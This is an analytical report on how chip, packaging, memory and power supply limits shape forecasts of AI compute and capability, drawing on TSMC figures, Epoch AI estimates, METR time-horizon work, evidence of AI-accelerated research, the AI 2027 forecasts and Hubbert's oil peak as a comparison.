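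| Time after the forecast | What can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Prices, and who gets the existing supply | Higher chip rents, a company leasing another's data centre |
| Months | Output from existing equipment | Faster lithography machines, fewer defective chips |
| One to two years | Machines in existing buildings, small power sources | Fitting out a finished factory, refurbished turbines |
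| Two to five years | New buildings and the factories that supply them | Chip factories, large data centres, transformer plants |
| Five years or more | The slowest power projects | New reactors, long transmission lines, many large turbines ordered now |

Companies are already relying heavily on responses that take months, such as upgrading existing machines. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML made €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrading machines already in customers' factories. The €3.3 billion was more than ASML had expected, because chipmakers wanted upgrades that let their machines process more wafers.

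TSMC's revenue gives a rough upper limit on what such measures can add within a year. In January 2026 the company expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected about 44%. The new forecast implied 11% more revenue than the first, in a year when TSMC could open almost no capacity that it had not already started building. Physical output probably increased by less, because TSMC may have sold more of its expensive products than it had assumed, and Wei admits that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

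These measures will also become less useful. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year. AI chip output could grow much faster because AI chips started from a small share (they brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025) and took over capacity from other products. Once AI uses most of the newest production lines, further growth will have to come from new factories or better chip designs. The response horizon for AI chips will therefore probably lengthen towards the end of the decade, unless the factories TSMC is building now create spare capacity.

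### Why the slowest input sets the pace

A data centre needs chips, a building and power, so computing capacity can grow only when the last of the three arrives. Suppose that extra chips take 18 months, a building 24 and a power supply 36. If companies order all three at once, the new capacity opens after 36 months. If the builder starts only when the power is ready, and the chipmaker starts only when the building is finished, it opens after 78 months.

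Real projects fall between these extremes, usually closer to the longer time because suppliers are cautious. TSMC wants to see data centres under construction, and utilities want signed agreements before they build a substation. These checks protect the suppliers but delay the effect of a new forecast on their investment. Large cloud companies shorten the wait by ordering equipment early.

Loosening one limit often raises output only a little, because the next limit is not much higher. In the earlier example, customers wanted 30 gigawatts, builders could finish 20, chipmakers could supply 24 and utilities could power 26. If builders raised their capacity by 10 gigawatts, output would rise by only 4, because chips would then be the limit. Raising chip supply by 6 gigawatts as well would add only 2 more, because power would then be the limit.

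The main limit has already moved from packaging and power to wafers and memory, which Chiam and colleagues found to be in short supply in 2026. Wafer production is in turn limited by other shortages. Wei said in June that TSMC was short of chipmaking equipment, and that the equipment makers blamed shortages of components from their own suppliers (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

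The limits are close together partly because suppliers plan around one another, as TSMC does when it matches packaging to wafers and chips to data centres. This avoids waste, but no input gets far ahead of the others, so a large increase in total computing capacity requires all of them to expand at once.

Even the people who control supply find it hard to say when it will catch up with demand. In June Wei expected the supply chain to find a balance, because companies did not want "to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". By October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said that customers were still raising their demand while TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

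### Response horizons for four quantities

The length of the response horizon depends on how large a change counts as noticeable. The estimates below are for a 10% increase over what would otherwise have happened, after a forecast that convinces most of the industry that demand will be much higher. A pessimistic forecast can have a noticeable effect sooner.

Installed compute responds more slowly than chip deliveries. Suppose that a forecast published in December 2026 raises chip deliveries by 15% from the middle of 2028. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, installed compute in the middle of 2029 will be only about 9% higher than without the forecast, because older chips will still make up part of the stock. The increase will reach 10% slightly over two and a half years after publication.

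For electricity, the answer depends on whether the forecast is about data centres' use or the national total. Data centres' consumption follows energised capacity, though operators can fill existing sites somewhat faster. Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. At that share, a 10% increase in their consumption would raise the national total by less than half a percent.

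| Quantity | Response horizon for a 10% increase | Main reason | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips delivered per year | 1 to 2 years | Chipmakers can convert machines and fit out existing buildings, but new factories take longer | How much capacity phones and other products give up, and whether memory keeps pace |
| Installed compute | 2 to 3 years | Extra chips have to accumulate in a large stock and need installing | How fast new designs raise the computing power of each wafer |
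| Energised data centre capacity, United States | 2 to 4 years | Grid studies, equipment and construction | How many sites use on-site generation or accept curtailment, and whether states pause approvals |
| Electricity use by data centres, United States | 2 to 4 years | Consumption depends on energised sites and the chips in them | How quickly operators fill the sites they have |
| Total electricity use, United States | 5 to 10 years or more | Data centres are a small part of the total, and large increases need new plants and lines | How fast data centres' share grows, and what happens to other demand |

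## What hardware limits mean for forecasts of AI capability

Installed compute takes two to three years to respond noticeably to a forecast, but what AI can do depends on more than the number of chips. The computing that goes into one purpose, such as training a developer's next model, can be written as a product:

effective compute = installed compute × share × efficiency

Share is the fraction of the world's installed compute that one developer devotes to a given purpose. Efficiency is how much useful work each unit of compute does, which depends mostly on software and model design. Only installed compute is slow to react. If a developer raises its training share from 2% of the world's chips to 3%, it has 50% more compute for training as soon as the chips are free, even if factories make no extra chips.

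### Who holds the chips

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, estimates that a single company holds 10% to 40% of the world's AI compute. A company's share depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or the chips its AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, but that its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's chips. OpenAI, which mostly rents chips, used 10% to 15% of all AI chips then running, and the five developers with the most compute together used less than half.

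A fast-growing developer can still gain a lot of computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Renting every AI chip running in the world then would have given it about nine times as much.

Epoch AI considers a simple case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry. Forecasts of a leading developer's compute should therefore become less sensitive to their audience as its share rises. Epoch AI calculates that for the two companies to continue quadrupling their compute after that point, the industry would have to more than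 double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

A company can switch its own chips from serving users to training even faster, but this is expensive when customers are waiting. It can also draw on its research chips, most of which run experiments rather than train the final model.

Outsiders rarely know how developers divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic expects those figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, as its chief executive has urged. An alarming forecast that led to such an agreement could therefore reduce the compute that goes into new models without idling any chips.

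### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures are based on chip sales. The 2.6-fold figure counts the 8-bit calculations the chips can do per second, while the 4.6-fold figure weights chips by an index of how well they run models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, this index also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

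Agents depend heavily on memory and fast connections. A coding agent builds up a long history of files, commands and results, which the model needs at every step. The server keeps intermediate results from processing this history in memory so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the high-bandwidth memory and that servers must also pass these results between machines efficiently. A chip with more memory and faster connections can therefore run many more agents, even if its calculating speed has risen much less.

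Benchmark results show that a newer chip can run far more AI agents than its calculation speed alone would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many a system can run at once without becoming too slow for users. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell system, and 1.4 for the older H200. The GB300 does only about two and a half times as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H200. The 41-fold difference applies to one large model that suits the newer system, and the world still has many older chips, so total capacity grew much less.

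Most of the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 therefore seems to come from better hardware, not better software. Nvidia settled the design of these chips well before 2026, so agent capacity could grow very fast without being sensitive to that year's forecasts. But software changes can increase that capacity within weeks or months. For example, operators can send each conversation to the machine that already stores its history, or move older material to cheaper memory.

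### A forecast that ties capability to compute

The evaluation group METR measures what AI can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work rather than the model's running time, since the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

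Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this measure if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Training and experimental compute tend to grow together, so halving compute growth then halves the growth of the time horizon.

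In this model, if algorithms stay the same, the horizon grows with training compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With that value, if experimental compute also rises tenfold, algorithms eventually improve almost ninefold and the horizon becomes nearly eight times as long.

They tested part of this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the results well across about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted.

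The projection of future compute combines OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, with the assumption that computing power per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Projected compute growth stays close to its earlier pace until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
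| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because models cover more of the distance after compute has slowed.

The assumption about algorithms matters most. In the main model, only compute limits research, so AI cannot speed it up by doing researchers' work. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the same equation, labour would make up for nearly all of the slowdown if AI made the effective amount of research labour grow tenfold a year.

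The model also relies on a period of steady growth. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did other factors, including staff, and two model families are too few to determine which factor caused the progress.

### Compute and time horizons in late 2026

The slowdown has not started, and current spending and plans are consistent with the paper's projection, in which growth slows only around 2028. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI plans to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2027. If that means 12, its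 capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, slightly slower than the threefold annual growth before then.

Time horizons have fitted the model less well. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, or growth of 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and found a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023, or almost sevenfold growth a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, in line with the longer trend for the largest training runs, so compute growth did not speed up along with time horizons.

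Progress may have been faster than the proportional model predicts because developers were putting a growing share of their compute spending into reinforcement learning. While that share was small, they could increase it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. The faster trend would then be temporary, and the proportional model could still hold over a longer period.

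The question is now hard to settle by measurement. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Succeeding at METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks is also different from doing a job. That month, Epoch AI gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

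The faster trend would also eliminate the four-year delay from a compute slowdown, because models would reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown began. A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 needs 3.4 more doublings to get there. That takes until spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or until summer 2027 if each takes 131 days.

### How far a shift in share moves the date

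Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bullish forecast has three effects over six months. The world has 3% more compute than it otherwise would, a developer raises the share it uses for training by 50%, and the developer's efficiency improves by 20%. Its effective training compute is then 85% higher than it would have been without the forecast. With the exponent of 0.454, its next model's time horizon is about 32% longer.

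At a doubling time of 131 days, that is worth 53 days of progress. The larger share accounts for 35 of those days, the better software for 16, and the extra chips for less than three. A developer can easily avoid the hardware limit by reallocating chips, but even a large reallocation brings a milestone forward by only weeks, because capability rises much more slowly than compute. These diminishing returns make forecasts of capability dates somewhat less sensitive to such changes.

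Hardware limits keep a forecast stable only against one-off changes. If research ran twice as fast, a milestone 15 months away would arrive in seven or eight months, and later ones would arrive years earlier.

### Automated research on fixed hardware

METR examined AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

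The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for judging whether hardware will slow research. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

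People who expect rapid acceleration generally accept that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, includes this constraint in her estimate of how much AI must speed up research labour to double the overall rate of progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so doubling it through software alone requires finding software improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, speeding up only the labour requires the square of that, or a four- to ninefold speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

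Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

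Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has helped but gives much more of the credit to chips. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, while Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

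software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute both rise fourfold, progress is four times as fast. Labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast and compute alone 1.9 times, so each accounts for about half of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once one counts the added research compute.

Under the same formula, ten times the labour still makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast on fixed hardware, compared with 3.2 times under Cotra's equal weights and no change in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. Both speed-ups depend on researchers always being able to make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or running them on smaller models. If some ideas work only at full scale, that will stop being possible at some point, but nobody has shown where.

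Automated researchers also run on chips. Epoch AI found in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. A year at that pace would multiply it about 4,000-fold, so either the growth will soon have to slow or the agents will have to take chips from experiments and customers.

The evidence from 2026 counts against the view that only compute limits research. It doesn't show how fast research would progress if a developer's compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute spending was rising about fourfold a year throughout. The best test would be to observe a developer that automated its research while keeping its research compute flat.

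### Which capability forecasts hardware protects

Hardware limits best protect forecasts of totals and upper limits from their audience's reactions. For example, widespread disbelief can't make it wrong to predict that no developer will train a model on more compute than the whole world has by June 2027. Reactions could much more easily change how much compute one developer uses, and so make a forecast of that amount wrong.

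| Forecast | What could change it soonest | Protection from hardware limits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents the world can run in six months | Better software for serving them | Strong |
| Largest training run possible next year | One company gathering more of the world's chips | Strong for the upper limit, weak below it |
| One developer's training compute next year | Renting chips, or moving them from users to training | Weak |
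| Longest time horizon of a public model in six months | Training choices and decisions to release or hold back a model | Weak, though diminishing returns limit the change |
| Date when AI does most AI research | Faster research, or rules that restrict it | Very weak |

Forecasts of particular skills are especially sensitive to their audience, because developers choose which skills to train for. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, two fields that developers had deliberately targeted and where computers can check the answers. If a well-known forecast names a benchmark as the sign of a breakthrough, a developer can, within months, use reinforcement learning to train a model on similar problems. The score would then rise sooner than predicted, perhaps with little improvement in other skills.

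Forecasts of rapid self-improvement could also be self-defeating. Tadepalli thinks the importance of experiments strengthens the case for regulating research compute. A government that took such a forecast seriously could slow progress by limiting how many chips developers use for research, long before it could change how many chips exist.

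## How forecasts of limited quantities have fared

If supply limits protect a forecast from its audience's reactions, forecasts of chips and data centre capacity should have smaller errors and need less revision than forecasts of demand. The record from 2024 to 2026 mostly fits this, but the difference is smaller than it first looks, and some supply forecasts were badly wrong.

### Epoch AI's four limits

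In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. The computation used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would take them from 5 × 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 probably needed. Epoch AI worked out the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Basis of the estimate | Largest run in 2030 (operations) |
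|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecast growth of American data centres, less other uses | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Packaging and memory output growing 30–100% a year | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Text, images and video on the internet | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Shortest possible time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected American data centre power capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90. Uses other than AI would take 60, and the best-supplied developer could put about 26% of the remaining 30, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on chips drawing 27 megawatts. The new run would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips, less precise arithmetic and a longer training time would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so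 it would draw about 6 gigawatts.

Communication delay limits how large a training run can be because a model learns from its data one batch at a time. Each batch has to pass through every layer and back before the next can start, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a run would take too long no matter how many chips it used.

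Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

By late 2026, packaging, memory and power had all grown faster than the 2024 study's central assumptions. TSMC had planned for about 34,000 wafers a month of CoWoS packaging by the end of 2024 and 60% growth a year after that, which gives 54,000 at the end of 2025 and 87,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoint of later estimates for 2025 is 70,000, 29% above the planned figure, and analysts expect about 100,000 for 2026, 15% above it. For high-bandwidth memory, the study cited SK Hynix's projection that demand would grow 60% a year. According to Micron figures that Epoch AI later used, the market grew 94%, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may account for part of the increase.

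Epoch AI's power forecast was close at first but may prove too low for 2026. It implied about 6.5 gigawatts for AI in North America at the end of 2025 and 9.5 a year later. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States, which implies that chips there needed roughly 7 gigawatts. If the industry adds 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, as Amodei expected, and the United States gets the same share, the country will end the year with 14 to 18 gigawatts, at least 50% more than forecast. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were predicting.

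Epoch AI also misjudged which input would run short. It did not expect wafers to be the main constraint, and assumed that about 20% of leading-edge wafers would go to AI chips. Wafers became one of the main limits in 2026, when AI was due to take nearly 60% of the 3-nanometre supply, by Chiam and colleagues' estimate.

The main conclusion has held despite these errors because the ranges were wide. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips available for one run ranged from the equivalent of 20 million H100s to 400 million. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 20 million, so the world would need 100 million if one developer gets a fifth of them. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027, years earlier than forecast.

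Epoch AI left open whether anyone will attempt such a run. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that no developer had trained a model with substantially more computing than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group was very unsure of this, since developers rarely publish the figures. If the group was right, the largest training run did not grow substantially for about a year, while the world's stock of chips tripled.

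### Revisions during 2026

Between January and October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue by 11%, bringing its expected growth for the year to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If TSMC made 11% more wafers than it had planned in January, supply responds to demand much faster than the lead times suggest.

Revenue is the number of wafers sold multiplied by the average revenue per wafer. TSMC's wafer capacity grew by about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the 2024 study. If TSMC sold 8% more wafers in 2026 than in 2025, average revenue per wafer rose by a third. If it had planned to sell 8% more and all the unexpected revenue came from extra wafers, it sold 20% more than in 2025, which is hard to believe with almost no new buildings.

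TSMC's product mix shifted towards 3-nanometre chips during the year. Revenue from these chips rose 70% between the first and third quarters, which accounts for about 60% of the growth in TSMC's total revenue. A 3-nanometre wafer sells for more than an older one, so the shift raised revenue even where the number of wafers stayed the same. But TSMC was also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, so the output of wafers suitable for the newest AI chips probably grew by more than total output did.

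Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also about 20% more powerful on average, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

The world total hardly departed from its trend in the quarter when TPUs rose 65%, so that rise is weaker evidence against a supply limit than it looks. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. Starting from the 4 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, that trend gives 6.3 million for the second quarter of 2026 and 8 million for the third. TPUs contributed about 1 million of that 1.7 million increase, so they seem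 to have supplied most of the quarter's normal growth instead of adding to it. Google must also have ordered most of these chips well before the summer, since by late 2025 TSMC had little more to offer it for 2026.

Cloud companies' spending plans changed more than a forecast of data centre capacity did. In May Epoch AI reported that the largest cloud companies had been increasing investment by about 70% a year and planned similar growth for 2026. By October TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to more than double their spending. Doubling means 18% more spending than 70% growth from the same starting amount, although the two groups of companies are not identical. SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American data centre capacity at the end of 2026 by less than 5% over six months, even for leased sites.

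Spending plans therefore changed the most, followed by TSMC's revenue and then buildings due within the year. One would expect this order if beliefs affect spending sooner than they affect factories and construction.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses to superintelligence within about three years. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted how many chips the world would have. He expected the average chip to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production, limited by packaging and memory, to grow 1.65-fold a year. Together, these give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

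Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 falls between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million running and 20 million sold. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It estimated that progress across all its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so compute did better than most of the others.

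Some of this accuracy was luck. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 6.7 million and that the stock tripled. These two errors had nearly cancelled out by December 2025, but they no longer do in 2026, when growth of 2.6-fold would bring the stock to about 52 million sold, or 42 million running, compared with the 40 million he forecast.

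Dean also thought a wafer shortage "very unlikely" within three years, but Chiam and colleagues reported a shortage 11 months later. Like Epoch AI, he got the total roughly right but misjudged what would limit it.

A gap of 10% is too small to mean much, because most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The result also depends on the unit. Dean counted processing power, but Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds much faster growth in the number of AI agents the same chips can run.

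The project's later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimate of overall progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but it dropped the late-2025 compute predictions from the score. The higher estimate is therefore not evidence of whether the hardware forecast held up.

### Forecasts of demand and capability

Most forecasters underestimated demand. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

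Forecasts of capability missed by even more. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

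Todd thinks one of his demand forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. His review scores forecasts of capabilities and revenue, many of them his own, but doesn't cover chips. *AI 2027* is better for directly comparing forecasts of supply and demand, because the same group made both on the same date.

| Forecast from April 2025 | Predicted | Later estimate | Difference |
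|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 16 million running, 20 million sold | −11% to +11% |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 42 million running, 52 million sold | +4% to +30% |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Up to $957 billion | Up to +60% |
| Leading company's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | +11% |
| Leading company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | +71% |

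(H100e means H100-equivalents. The chip figures for 2026 assume 2.6-fold growth, and the later spending figure is nine cloud companies' total investment, some of which has nothing to do with AI.)

After eight months, the scenario's revenue forecast was about as accurate as its chip forecast. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 did worse over a similar period, underestimating AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. But after a year and a half, the scenario's revenue forecast had missed by more than twice as much as its chip forecast. Spending also exceeded its forecast by more than the number of chips did, as expected in a shortage, when part of any extra money goes to higher prices.

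Percentages exaggerate the contrast, though, because revenue was growing much faster than the stock of chips. Measured in time, the supply forecast was still more accurate, but not by much. On Dean's path, the world would reach 42 million H100-equivalents two or three weeks into 2027 and 52 million in mid-April, so the stock is between a few weeks and three and a half months ahead of the forecast. The scenario put the leading company's revenue at about $55 billion by the end of 2026, so it would have passed $65 billion early in 2027. Anthropic reached that level four or five months sooner.

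Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast had a similar pattern of errors. She used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to predict when AI would become transformative. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that she was close on spending and computing power per dollar. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to an error of about 65-fold. Her success with spending fits the thesis less well, because companies can change their budgets much faster than they can change chip prices.

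### American oil before shale

Forecasters can also rely too much on a limit. In March 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He assumed that drillers could recover 150 to 200 billion barrels in total, and drew a bell-shaped curve of yearly output with an area equal to that total.

Hubbert's forecast of US oil production looked right for decades. According to the US Energy Information Administration, production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. Oil prices rose about tenfold between 1973 and 1980, and the number of active drilling rigs more than tripled. Output outside Alaska fell anyway, from 9.4 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 7 million in 1981. New fields in Alaska brought the national total back to 9 million in 1985, but by 2008 it had fallen to 5 million.

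Drillers then learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale by cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid. The price of oil had roughly tripled between 2003 and 2008, which made the method worth using on a large scale. Production reached 9.4 million barrels a day in 2015 and broke the 1970 record in 2018. In 2019 it reached 12.3 million, when even Hubbert's higher curve implied less than 2 million.

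The limit held for 38 years and was then overcome within about seven. Hubbert had estimated how much oil people could recover with the methods of his time, and higher prices alone did little to change that amount. His forecast failed because the methods changed, and calculating lead times would not have revealed that change.

Limits on AI have eased sooner. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, and the 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out held for only about two years. A forecaster who treats the supply of EUV machines as a limit for 2029 has to assume that nobody will find a much better way to use them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes roughly that assumption and projects that the limited supply of EUV machines will slow the growth of the world's AI compute to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, well below the AI Futures Project's earlier projection.

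### How to test for insensitivity

All of this evidence concerns accuracy, and an accurate forecast can still strongly affect the outcome it predicts. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 0.6, a published forecast of 27.5 gigawatts would be exactly right, but only because people built 7.5 gigawatts more in response. A large error also doesn't prove that a forecast affected its outcome. The packaging forecast for 2025 was 22% too low, and nothing suggests that publishing it caused the difference.

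The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only about a dozen forecasts, nearly all from one boom, so a single surprise about demand can make most of them wrong in the same direction. Their horizons run from a few months to six years. Some of the most interesting forecasts can't be scored yet, including the slowdown in compute that Whitfill and colleagues expect from about 2028.

A better test is how output changed after people suddenly changed their minds about AI. The clearest case is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. But its shipments of data centre chips rose by 42%, from 2.64 million to 3.76 million, according to figures in the 2024 study. Most of the increase in sales therefore came from higher prices and more powerful chips.

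Even so, 42% in a year is far more than the response horizons estimated for 2026 would allow, although some of it would have happened without ChatGPT. Spare capacity probably explains the difference. Nvidia had written down unsold inventory three months before ChatGPT's release, and Dean cites reports that TSMC's advanced lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Forecasts of chip output are insensitive to their audience only while factories are full, so a forecaster should check how busy factories are before relying on a supply limit.

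Nvidia's share price fell after DeepSeek's announcement in January 2025, but chip sales kept growing that year. This is a weaker test because investors' pessimism faded too quickly to show how a lasting loss of confidence would have affected sales.

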